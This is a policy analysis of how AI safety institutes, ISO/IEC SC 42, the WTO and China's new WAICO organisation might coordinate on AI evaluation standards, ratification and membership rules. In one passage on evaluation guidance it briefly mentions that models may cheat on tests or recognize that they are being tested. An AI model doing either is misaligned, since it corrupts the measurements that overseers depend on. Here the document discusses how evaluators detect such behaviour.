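If these terms had been in force in 1990, the WHO would have had a clear duty to investigate the thyroid cases, and the IAEA could not have claimed that the subject was mainly its own. But the terms would not have funded the research. The WHO's European office started a project on thyroid cancer in the affected countries, but it never had enough money. An agreement that gives one organization the job of assessing harm should therefore also specify the source of its budget, preferably governments' regular contributions and not the body that promotes the technology.

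## AI safety institutes and the standards bodies ISO, IEC and ITU

The network of AI safety institutes appears to have no formal link with ISO, the IEC or the ITU. The IAEA can sign agreements with the UN and the WHO in its own name because a treaty created it, but the network has neither a founding treaty nor legal personality. Its members reach the standards bodies one country at a time, by persuading a national standards body to propose or vote for a text. In the clearest case so far, Singapore has proposed a standard for testing chatbots and similar systems, citing tests that the institutes ran together.

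### From a statement of intent to a measurement network

AI safety institutes are government offices that test advanced AI models and study how to make them safer. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union said they wanted to connect these offices. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published, they said they intended to share information about models, create tests together where appropriate, and "promote the development and adoption of international standards". The statement imposed no legal duties and did not name the standards bodies the institutes would approach.

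The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 and issued a mission statement that day describing its members as technical organizations. The members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

This list differs slightly from that of the governments that issued the Seoul statement. Germany and Italy had also been potential members, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), by the Washington think tank CSIS. But in September 2024 the US secretaries of state and commerce confirmed that Kenya would be the final member for now, so Germany and Italy take part only through the European Commission.

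In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and gave the network its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's evolving priorities. The United States had already renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes as a move away from "safety". The new names suggest that the network will present its work to standards bodies as measurement rather than as safety policy, though they may not change much in practice, since testing was always the institutes' main work.

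In San Diego, the UK also became the network's coordinator. This gives standards bodies an office to contact, but nothing suggests that the coordinator can sign an agreement for the other nine members.

China and India are the most important AI countries outside the network. Its members planned to meet at India's AI Impact Summit in early 2026, but India was still not one of its ten members that July. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay suggests linking the institutes' work with the UN's scientific panel on AI, so that more of the world helps decide what to measure. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups.

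### The institutes' first common method

After San Diego, the network listed eight points on which its members agreed and five open questions, which the UK's AI Security Institute set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agreed, for example, that evaluators should decide what they want to measure before they start, report how uncertain their results are, and consider different languages and cultures. They had not settled whether a test should start from a risk model, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Without such a theory, a government can learn that a model scores well in biology without knowing how worried it should be about that result.

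In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, which test models that other organizations built. It covers automated tests, in which software grades a model's answers, often with the help of another language model.

The guidance is most specific about elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows the ability that evaluators want to measure. If evaluators adjust their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, the score will probably be too high. They should therefore divide the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, typically 70 to 80 percent for adjusting the prompts, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final score. Evaluators should also compare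 a sample of the automatic grades with human judgments, and read transcripts for signs that the model cheated or recognized that it was being tested.

The guidance excludes several kinds of testing that are important for safety. It does not cover red teaming, in which testers try to get around a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out most of the problems specific to testing agents, which are AI systems that use tools and act without step-by-step instructions. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results either, so the institutes have agreed on how to run one kind of test well but not on which results would make a model too dangerous to release.

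Much of the method comes from the United States. The guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the US agency for measurement and technical standards, which houses the American institute. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the preliminary consensus from San Diego reflected many of the institute's efforts, and that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. China or India might see the method as an American one that nine other members have endorsed, although its origin does not make it worse.

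The network next plans to agree on more guidance, particularly on agents. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions the need to coordinate with standards bodies but gives no procedure for it.

### The ISO and IEC committee on AI

ISO and the IEC write their AI standards in a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). They set it up in 2017, and it first met in April 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat.

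SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO listed 31 participating members, which vote, and 16 observing members, and the committee had published only six standards. By August 2024 it had 39 participating members and 26 observing members, according to Kristina Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). Its members include China, India and Brazil, which are not in the institutes' network. In late 2024 China's national body supplied the head of one of SC 42's working groups.

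The best-known standards from SC 42 deal with organizations and vocabulary more than with dangerous abilities:

- ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI concepts and terms.
- ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk.
- ISO/IEC 42001 is the management system standard for AI.
- The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems.

In June 2026 ISO listed 25 outside organizations with a category A liaison to the committee, including the WTO, the OECD, the ITU, UNESCO and MLCommons, an industry association that produces AI benchmarks. Three more had category C liaisons. The institutes' network was not on either list, but the European Commission, one of the network's members, had a category A liaison.

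SC 42 seems willing to admit outsiders, since it had 19 category A liaisons in November 2024. The network's lack of legal form may be the greater obstacle. ISO normally expects a liaison organization to be a legal entity and to have open membership, and the network meets neither condition. If it became an association, as the FSB did, it would still have to change how it admits members.

### How the three standards bodies cooperate

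ISO and the IEC share SC 42, but the ITU works on AI separately, so the three bodies need a way to avoid overlap. In 2001 they set up a partnership called the World Standards Cooperation. ITU's *World Standards Cooperation* lists the partnership's purposes as strengthening the three bodies' voluntary standards systems, promoting the use of their standards, and resolving outstanding issues in their technical cooperation. The partnership has mostly organized workshops, training and promotion.

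An AI safety body that wanted a link with ISO, IEC and ITU could start there. But an agreement with the three secretariats would not bind the national bodies when they vote, as the ILO learned in its dispute with ISO.

On 2 December 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU issued a Seoul Statement of their own at a summit with more than 300 participants from 65 countries. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists the four commitments they made: to consider AI's social effects when they write standards, to improve their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other, to involve a wider range of people, and to work with companies and governments on training. None of the commitments deals with tests for dangerous capabilities or gives the institutes a role.

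The institutes met the same week in San Diego, on the other side of the Pacific. Both groups were working on international methods for trustworthy AI, and many of the same governments took part in both meetings. A government that wanted the groups to coordinate could start by sending the same officials to both.

SC 42 is probably a better place to start than the ITU for an institute that wants to influence a standard. Fort notes that critics accuse the ITU of weak procedures that let through poor or politically motivated proposals, and that several large American companies have left it.

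### From an institute's tests to a committee vote

Singapore's proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, concerns systems that generate text from written prompts. It would set out how to assess their quality, including their safety, by methods such as red teaming. Several national standards bodies have published details of the project, so readers can trace it from the institutes' tests to the committee.

| Step | Who acts | Date for 42119-8 |
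|---|---|---|
| Trying out methods | Japan's institute and the network | October 2024 to February 2025 |
| Proposal | Singapore | Between February and June 2025 |
| Vote on whether to start | National bodies in SC 42 | Closed on 10 June 2025 |
| Start of the project | A joint working group | 12 September 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts whom the national bodies appoint | In progress in June 2026 |
| Vote on the text | National bodies in SC 42 | Still to come in June 2026 |

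The institutes supplied some of the practical experience behind the proposal. Japan's institute released a guide to red teaming in October 2024, and the network ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, which contains the text of the proposal, cites all three as examples of how institutes combine different ways of testing. It argues that current methods are fragmented and that industry is asking for a standard.

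The proposal had to come from Singapore's side of SC 42 because the network has no right to make one. Enterprise Singapore, the government agency that represents the country at ISO, promoted it together with IMDA, the regulator for media and digital technology. Their press release, *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), traces the proposal to IMDA's own testing tools. It mentions Singapore's AI safety institute as part of the country's wider work on trusted AI but does not credit the institute with the proposal. The institutes' tests were therefore one source among several.

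National bodies then voted on whether SC 42 should take up the work. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) gave members twelve weeks to vote on another new proposal. If the ballot on Singapore's proposal was the same length, it opened in March 2025. The Serbian standards body, ISS, records the end of the vote in *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. BSI, the British member, invited public comments on the proposal. An institute can use this stage to argue within its own country for or against a project.

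The project began three months later, according to DIN's German entry for it, *Artificial intelligence*. SC 42 gave it to a working group it shares with the ISO and IEC committee on software engineering. In November 2024 both heads of that group came from BSI, the UK's standards body. The UK also coordinates the institutes' network, so it is especially well placed to pass on what the institutes learn.

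Drafting takes most of the time. In June 2026, a year after the vote, ISO still listed 42119-8 as a newly registered project, although the working group had prepared a draft. Institute staff can join the drafting if their national body appoints them as experts. The participating members will later vote on the finished text, which needs a two-thirds majority. The document will be a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing and which can later become a full standard.

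Two related documents suggest how long the rest of the work on 42119-8 may take. SC 42 approved work on a report about benchmarking in April 2023, and the report reached the publication stage in February 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC TR 42106*. If 42119-8 also takes 34 months from its start, it will reach that stage around July 2028. The last steps can be fast. An overview of AI testing in the same series as 42119-8 went from a released draft in May 2025 to the publication stage that August, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025).

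The institutes' July 2026 guidance could follow the same route. One member institute would have to take it to its national standards body. Even if that body proposed it immediately, a standard would probably not appear before 2029.

The United States is trying to shorten the drafting stage with "zero drafts". NIST has set up a group in its AI consortium, which includes companies and universities, to write as complete a draft on testing as possible. NIST will then submit it to standards committees run by the private sector. Delegates from other countries may object if the main choices seem to have been made in Washington. FedScoop reports that the consortium has published no records of its earlier meetings or results, which is unlikely to reassure those delegates.

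The network's guidance would fail the WTO's membership test because members join the network by invitation. A text that SC 42 adopted would have a much better claim to meeting that test, despite the doubt about Taiwan.

### Which countries should write the standards

In August 2024, before the network existed, Fort proposed three models for the institutes' role. She rated each on how quickly it could respond to new technology, how legitimate other countries would consider it, and how much expertise it would have. The ratings are her judgments, but they can be roughly checked against later events.

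In her first model, the governments that signed the Seoul statement write standards among themselves and may later offer them to SC 42. She rated this model high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy. She thought it would suit safety thresholds for the most capable AI models, because like-minded countries could agree more easily on how much risk to accept.

The network is the closest thing to this model, and it has achieved much less than Fort hoped. It produced its first guidance twenty months after its launch, and that guidance sets no thresholds. Fort had warned that most institutes, including the British one, would need wider mandates and more staff before they could write standards. The American institute now has "Standards" in its name, but the network still describes its work as best practice. Fort's low rating for legitimacy looks right, since the membership is almost as narrow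 as it was in Seoul.

The second model would bring in China, either alongside the whole group or in talks with the United States alone. Fort rated it medium for speed and legitimacy and high for expertise. She suggested starting with subjects that build trust, such as incident response plans, and thought preparations for the 2025 summit in France might provide an occasion. She expected the main obstacle to be American suspicion of China's role in international standards.

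The institutes have not created such a track, but American and Chinese experts meet in SC 42. Both countries were due to take part in its April 2026 meeting in Singapore with more than 35 national bodies. This gives them some of the contact Fort wanted, but two rivals can hardly discuss their most sensitive concerns in a forum with about 250 experts.

In Fort's third model, SC 42 writes the standards, while each institute advises its national standards body and may supply an expert to a working group. She rated it high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise. She noted that ISO usually revises a standard only every five years, although a committee can start earlier.

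Most progress has followed the third model. Fort thought it would suit shared vocabulary and technical compatibility, and that the smaller group would be better at writing testing standards. But SC 42 is now considering a testing standard that cites the institutes' work. The timetable supports her low rating for speed. Her rating for expertise seems too harsh, because national bodies can appoint specialists from companies, universities and institutes. However, the number of experts does not show how many have tested an advanced model.

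Fort treated the three models as compatible, and 42119-8 combines two of them. The institutes tested AI models in a small group, and a member country then took some of that experience to the larger group. Fort had predicted an "AISI effect", in which other countries copy standards because they trust the institutes behind them. Singapore's proposal refers to the joint tests, which is a small sign of this effect, but Singapore was already a member of the network. A proposal from Brazil or India that relied on the institutes' methods would be better evidence.

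### Duplication, speed and access to models

Businesses and standards bodies have reason to ask why the institutes write guidance at all. An evaluator testing a language model can already consult NIST's draft, the network's guidance and SC 42's report on benchmarking, and will later have 42119-8. If these texts give conflicting advice, companies may have to repeat tests for different customers or governments.

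*AI governance and standards* (2025), published by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business lobby, defends the existing standards organizations. It argues that their procedures are mature, based on WTO principles, and take the time needed to hear from a broad range of contributors. The ICC's members have an interest in keeping the work where their own experts help write the standards. The argument is still good, because a method that only ten governments have agreed on may not work well in other languages, or for evaluators with much less computing power.

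But SC 42 has its own problem with overlap. The proposal for 42119-8 lists more than a dozen other standards and drafts that the new text must fit, including one on evaluating language systems that covers much of the same ground. The working groups have to coordinate to avoid contradicting one another, and they would have to do most of this work even without the institutes' guidance.

The institutes' defenders reply that standards committees are too slow and too far from the most advanced models. They are largely right about speed. The institutes took about seven months after their December 2025 meeting to turn general points of agreement into detailed guidance, while SC 42 took almost three years to produce its benchmarking report. This comparison somewhat overstates the institutes' advantage, because they had NIST's draft to build on and far fewer members to satisfy.

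Access to advanced models is harder to judge. Institutes such as the UK's test these models, whereas SC 42 only writes documents. Engineers from AI companies can sit on national committees, and they may know the models better than any government. But they cannot always share what they know, and their employers have a stake in how demanding a test is. An institute has no product to sell and can check whether a proposed method works on a current model.

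The institutes also have the advantage of being able to keep parts of their tests secret. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should share as much as possible about their methods but withhold some details, such as test questions about biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards. Publishing these details could help an attacker. It could also make the test unreliable, because a model trained on the questions will score higher than it should. ISO sells its standards to anyone, so a committee can standardize how to prepare and run such a test but not the questions.

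The objection seems strongest for vocabulary, management and general testing procedure, which SC 42 already covers and where a wide membership is useful. The institutes have the better case for methods that change with each generation of models, and for tests that only a few trusted people should see.

The two documents on testing already divide the work in roughly this way, though perhaps not by design. The network's guidance recommends specific percentages and can change as soon as ten members agree. The proposal for 42119-8 deliberately leaves out figures such as a minimum number of prompts, so that the standard will not go out of date as quickly. A company could therefore comply by running a test too small to find much. SC 42 could reduce this problem by citing the institutes' guidance in the standard. ISO's drafting rules allow references to other bodies' documents that are publicly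 available and widely accepted, and the network would not need legal personality for its guidance to be cited.

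## The World AI Cooperation Organization and the UN's AI bodies

The institutes' network would probably have to become a legal entity before ISO admitted it as a liaison. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) will be able to make agreements in its own name once enough states have accepted its founding treaty, which was signed in July 2026. But no G7 country was among its first 37 signatories, and the United States could block it at the WTO with a single objection.

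The UN has created a scientific panel and a yearly conference on AI governance. Neither has its own legal personality, so neither can sign an agreement with WAICO. The UN itself can, and WAICO's treaty encourages WAICO to approach the UN first.

### What the treaty empowers WAICO to do

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has described the treaty article by article. Article 2 sets out four purposes. WAICO is to develop and apply AI that puts people first and is available to all, widen international cooperation on fair terms, narrow the gap in access between countries, and deal jointly with AI's risks while promoting safe and trustworthy systems. Article 3 confines WAICO to civilian AI and lists six functions:

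- It matches members that need AI technology with members that can supply it.
- It helps members build up their skills and capacity.
- It aligns development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and promotes interoperability.
- It strengthens scientific cooperation and encourages open-source development.
- It promotes global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work on the subject.
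- It cooperates with other international organizations.

The last function expressly gives WAICO the power to form links, so WAICO can cite Article 3 as its authority for an agreement that stays within civilian AI. A body without such a clause might have to argue that the power was implied.

It is less clear whether the organization can write standards or only align them. Interfax, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*, reports that the Russian government describes the alignment function as making technical standards more consistent. Kazakhstan's notice on the agreement mentions common approaches to standardization, according to Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. Both descriptions would fit an organization that persuades its members to use the same standards, whoever wrote them.

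Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce legally binding principles and guidelines without another treaty, but none of the functions he lists gives it that power. Governments that want an organization to bind them normally say so in its founding text, as they did for the Security Council in the UN Charter. So a WAICO standard would most likely be a recommendation.

The treaty also contains little on safety. Addressing risks is one of WAICO's purposes, but none of its six functions is to test models, collect incident reports or inspect developers. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a project that represents European standards organizations in China, lists three priorities for WAICO's work: building capacity, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. On this evidence, an organization that made an agreement with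 WAICO would be dealing with a body closer to a development agency than a safety regulator. The Council, WAICO's decision-making body, may set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, so it could add a testing committee later without amending the treaty.

### How the Council would approve an agreement

WAICO has two organs, the Council and a Secretariat that carries out the Council's decisions. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session, taking fair geographical spread into account, but the treaty does not define the chairperson's powers. The Council's rules of procedure will presumably have to settle who can sign agreements with other organizations, and a partner would want to see those rules before signing one.

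Under Article 7, a plenary session can take decisions only if at least two-thirds of all members attend. Members must first try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt the decision.

With its 29 original members, WAICO could pass a decision with 14 votes, not 13 as Magliveras calculates. Two-thirds of 29 is 19⅓, so 20 members must attend. Two-thirds of 20 is 13⅓, so 14 must vote in favor if all 20 vote. With 38 members, the same rules require 26 to attend and 18 to vote in favor. Fewer votes could be enough if some members abstain, since organizations usually don't count abstaining members as voting.

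Under this procedure, WAICO can approve a link more easily than the WTO can. One dissenting member could delay an agreement with the UN or ISO but could not block it if enough of the others supported it.

WAICO can begin with only three members, and two of them would then make a quorum. Magliveras warns that one vote could carry a decision, but this is true only if the other member abstains, because two-thirds of two votes is more than one. Still, two governments that agreed could adopt the rules of procedure and the first budget before most signatories had joined.

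The Council may also give observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organizations, according to SESEC. The WTO and the ITU would qualify, and the European Union might too. ISO and the IEC are private associations, so WAICO would need another arrangement with them, such as a memorandum of understanding.

The institutes' network does not fit the observer rule either. Kenya is the only one of the first 37 signatories that also belongs to the network. It could pass public guidance between the two bodies without an agreement between them, but it would need the other institutes' permission to share anything confidential.

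### Who would pay

Under Article 9, WAICO's members pay annual contributions, and its Council can also accept funds from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, as long as the funds do not restrict or distort WAICO's purposes or functions. WAICO may also keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that it can charge for services.

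The Council sets members' contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. That scale has ten classes, plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider each country's level of development and ability to pay. A member can leave with at least a year's notice, but it must still pay what it already owes.

A safety partner would have reason to look closely at the other income. If a developer funded a WAICO program that tested that developer's models, the Council's approval of the gift would do little to reassure anyone else. Revenue from cooperative projects raises a problem similar to the IAEA's, because WAICO could earn money by spreading the technology whose risks it is supposed to address. An agreement on joint safety work could require WAICO to name each study's funders and keep the project's customers off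 the team that writes it.

### Who has joined, and whether the treaty is in force

Accounts of WAICO's size differ, mainly because they date from different weeks. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) records that representatives of 29 countries signed on 16 July. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, but it did not name the latest one.

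The list SESEC published in August has 37 member countries: 16 in Asia, including Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. India was not on it. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members account for nearly half of the world's land and population. Their share of the population is closer to 40 percent by ordinary population figures, and well over a third of those people live in China.

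Most of these countries are not yet bound by the treaty, because signing it is only a first step. Article 15 requires three ratifications before the treaty takes effect. The standing committee of China's parliament approved the treaty on 6 November 2026 in a one-sentence decision, published by 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first to ratify and spoke of preparations to get the organization running, according to 第一财经 (Yicai) in *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

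Russia came next. On 18 November, Вести.ru (Vesti) reported in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement. In it, he instructed the foreign ministry to notify China, whose government keeps the official record of which states have joined.

Counting Russia's acceptance, the agreement has two ratifications. The Russian business site Клерк.ру (Klerk) nevertheless reports that it takes effect on 26 November 2026 (*Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*). The article gives the same date for the Russian decree and names no third country. A third government may have completed its procedures in time, or Klerk may equally have applied the decree's date to the whole treaty. Until China announces a third ratification, a cautious partner should treat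 entry into force as unconfirmed.

Representatives of the signatories have already met in Beijing, at what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls WAICO's first summit. Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics, and one of them said some members had received the idea well. Iran also called for affordable access to computing power and models, criticized technology restrictions, and urged action against the military use of AI. The article reports no decision on these proposals.

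The Council could create the ethics department under its power to set up subsidiary bodies. It could do much less about military AI, because Article 3 confines WAICO to civilian uses. If the meeting took place before the treaty was in force, its participants could agree on plans but not adopt Council decisions, because the Council did not yet legally exist.

### The UN's panel, Dialogue and working group

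On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Генеральная Ассамблея ООН, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025). The resolution followed up on the Pact for the Future, a UN declaration from September 2024.

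The panel's forty experts serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and summarize it each year in a report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The panel presents the report to the Dialogue, where governments discuss AI governance with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The panel and the Dialogue, like WAICO, cover only non-military AI.

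The Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. The resolution asked for a summary by the session's two co-chairs rather than a negotiated agreement. The co-chairs of the next session, planned for New York in 2027, are to look for common ground on priorities, which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. As Magliveras writes, none of this can produce binding regulation, and nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty.

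He sees an opening for WAICO here. He asks why the UN should not involve WAICO in the Dialogue as an organization, alongside its member states, if it produced detailed rules. He also asks whether the panel could avoid relying on WAICO's work if it had to draft a legal instrument on AI.

WAICO could plausibly take part in the Dialogue, since the Dialogue exists to hear many participants and makes no binding decisions. WAICO is much less likely to have a role in drafting law. The General Assembly asked the panel to assess science, and the panel could not write a legal instrument unless the Assembly changed its mandate. The panel can cite good research from WAICO without an agreement between them.

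The UN's agencies coordinate their AI work through the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which the ITU and UNESCO lead together. The group works under the Chief Executives Board, where the heads of UN organizations meet. Its members are secretariats, so they can share plans and avoid giving a government contradictory advice, much as the four organizations do in the Platform for Collaboration on Tax, but they cannot commit their member states to a standard.

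The heads of the IAEA and the WTO also sit on the Chief Executives Board, although neither organization is a specialized agency. WAICO's head might therefore gain a seat without WAICO becoming one. In the meantime, the ITU and UNESCO could invite WAICO staff to particular discussions if the other agencies did not object.

### The proposal for a standards exchange

In 2024, a UN advisory body proposed a further link, an AI standards exchange. The Secretary-General had convened the body in October 2023 to make recommendations on international AI governance, and its members served in a personal capacity. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (治理人工智能，助力造福人类, 2024), also recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, which the General Assembly later created in modified form.

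The exchange would bring standards bodies together with technology companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel. They would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring and evaluating AI systems, discuss the quality of those standards, and identify gaps. The exchange would not write standards, so ISO, the IEC and the ITU would continue to draft them.

The General Assembly did not include the exchange in resolution 79/325. The ITU has since opened an online database of AI standards under a similar name, which does part of what the exchange was meant to do. But evaluating standards is harder than collecting them, and a regulator who finds two tests for the same dangerous capability in a database still needs to know which one gives reliable results.

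The proposed exchange would fit WAICO's function of aligning standards fairly well. WAICO could report which standards its members use and where a test does not work in their languages, without first becoming a standards body. The exchange would also give it regular contact with ISO and the IEC, which the observer rule in its treaty does not cover. The drawback for WAICO is that participants could publicly compare its recommendations with existing standards and conclude that some of the recommendations were unnecessary.

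### What three formal links would require

Suppose WAICO is in force with all 38 signatories as members. Different groups would decide whether it gets a relationship agreement with the UN, a liaison with the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, and observer status in the WTO's committee on technical barriers to trade.

| Link | Who decides outside WAICO | Can one government block it? | WAICO's main difficulty |
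|---|---|---|---|
| UN relationship agreement | The General Assembly, and the Economic and Social Council if WAICO becomes a specialized agency | No | Overlap with the ITU and UNESCO |
| ISO liaison | National bodies in the subcommittee, and ISO's central office | No | Little technical work to offer yet |
| WTO observer status | All WTO members in the committee | Yes | Opposition from governments outside WAICO |

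The UN agreement looks the most achievable. WAICO's treaty already commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter and to convergence with the UN's work. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, although this created no legal tie. Because WAICO deals with economic and social matters, it could apply to become a specialized agency or ask for a separate agreement like the IAEA's.

The General Assembly usually approves such agreements without a vote, but it can hold one if necessary. If all 193 members voted and a simple majority was enough, WAICO would need 97 votes. Its members could supply at most 38, so it would have to persuade at least 59 other governments, which would not need to include the United States.

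The harder negotiation would be over how to divide responsibility for AI. If WAICO asked the UN to recognize it as the leading organization on AI, the ITU and UNESCO would have reason to object, and the UN's dealings with the IAEA in 1957 suggest that agreeing on the wording could take some time. WAICO could begin with observer status in the General Assembly, which the Assembly reserves for states and intergovernmental organizations. Its staff could then follow debates without the organizations first having to settle that division.

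As a treaty organization, WAICO would meet ISO's requirement that a liaison organization be a legal entity, which the institutes' network does not meet. Its membership rules are also fairly open by ISO's standards. The subcommittee's participating members would then have to decide whether WAICO could contribute enough. At present it would struggle to show that it does enough for category A. It could ask for category B, or wait until it had experts to offer and apply under category C.

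WAICO members China and Brazil already vote in the subcommittee, so either country's national body could now propose a text that WAICO had prepared, much as Singapore proposed a text after the institutes' tests. A liaison would let WAICO's own staff explain the draft to other delegations.

Observer status at the WTO would be much harder to get. WAICO could show that its work on technical standards is relevant, and its Council could offer the WTO observer status at WAICO in return. At least thirty of the 37 countries on SESEC's list belong to the WTO, but thirty is under a fifth of the WTO's membership.

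But any WTO member can block the application, as the United States has done to the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which nearly every country has joined. Taiwan could also object, and would have a good argument because it cannot join WAICO. If the application were refused, WAICO's members could still submit its papers to the committee under their own names, but other governments would then treat the papers as the views of those members, not as the advice of an international organization.

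### Whether WAICO is open enough for trade law

Observer status would not make WAICO's documents international standards. WAICO would still have to be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members.

*WAICO emerges* (2026), a comment from Ludovika, a Hungarian university, describes WAICO as aiming to be universal and open. Article 10 of the treaty opens WAICO to all states, but several WTO members are not states. The EU would lose little from this limit to states, because each of its 27 countries could apply. Hong Kong and Macao could at most take part through China's delegation. Taiwan has no realistic way in, because the host government regards it as part of China.

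Because the TBT Agreement refers to "relevant bodies", a WTO member's standards agency may be able to take part even where its government cannot join. The Agreement does not require an international body to have its own constitution, so WAICO's Council could try to set up a separate standards committee and admit agencies from all WTO members, under the names those members use at the WTO. WAICO's treaty would have to allow non-members on a subsidiary body, and China would have to accept an agency from "Chinese Taipei" on the committee. China accepts that name at the WTO, but Taiwan's seat there follows from the rules of an organization that China did not design.

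Requiring Council approval for new members causes a separate problem. In the tuna dispute, the Appellate Body found that a small treaty organization was closed because any existing party could block a new party from joining. WAICO is more open because its Council can override a single objection, but if 26 members attended and all voted, nine could reject an application. The treaty gives no criteria for admission, so those nine would not have to explain their decision.

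WAICO's Council could make approval a formality by adopting a standing decision to approve every state that applies, but it would have to do so before anyone started drafting. Without such a decision, and without some arrangement for Taiwan, WAICO would probably fail the test.

The test also limits what WAICO can do for its own members. If WAICO recommended one method for testing household robots and ISO published another, a WAICO member that belongs to the WTO would normally have to base its technical regulations on the ISO method. Citing a Council decision would not be enough to justify using the WAICO method instead.

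### A body without the G7 or the EU

WAICO's supporters say it gives a voice to countries that other arrangements leave out. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping presents it as China's answer to the call of the Global South, and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, says it could become a leading institution for AI. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in China's 经济日报 (Economic Daily), argues that AI governance is fragmented, lags behind the technology, and badly underrepresents developing countries.

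These are the views of WAICO's founders and Chinese state media, but the complaint about representation is sound. Both the institutes' network and the FSB leave most countries without a seat. If Zambia or Laos wants to influence AI rules, it has few other organizations where it would be a founding member with a full vote.

Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He called WAICO a natural development of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. His argument that every country needs a seat supports the UN's own Dialogue at least as well as it supports WAICO, because every UN member can already take part in the Dialogue.

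Critics think WAICO mainly serves China. A comment published by CEIAS, a Central European research institute that studies Asia, describes WAICO as built to normalize Beijing's alternative to rights-based AI governance. It calls Serbia's membership a "wake-up call" for Europe but concedes that China's bid to lead AI governance remains more aspirational than effective. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or, in practice, the adoption of Chinese-led standards. Most members have limited technical capacity, so they may find it hard to question what a much stronger partner offers.

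Another CEIAS comment suggests that treating WAICO mostly as a norm-setting body may be the wrong starting point. The treaty supports this reading. China could have more influence through training courses, open-source models and supply agreements than through a Council vote on standards. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* likewise argues that WAICO does not need formal authority to shape how the world uses AI, and warns Western governments against dismissing it as theater.

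If that is right, refusing WAICO formal links would do little to contain it. A ministry that trains its staff on one country's systems will probably keep buying systems that work the same way. Outsiders could learn more from WAICO's courses than from its legal status, for example by checking whether instructors teach ISO and IEC standards or Chinese national ones. An ISO liaison might even make them more likely to teach the ISO and IEC standards, since WAICO's staff would know the international drafts while they were being written.

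Magliveras expects the EU will never want to join, if only because it already has its AI Act. That is a weak reason to stay out, since the EU also has detailed food laws and still takes part in Codex. Distrust of an organization that China designed and hosts is a more likely reason. The EU could still ask to observe, which would let it follow the work without appearing to endorse it.

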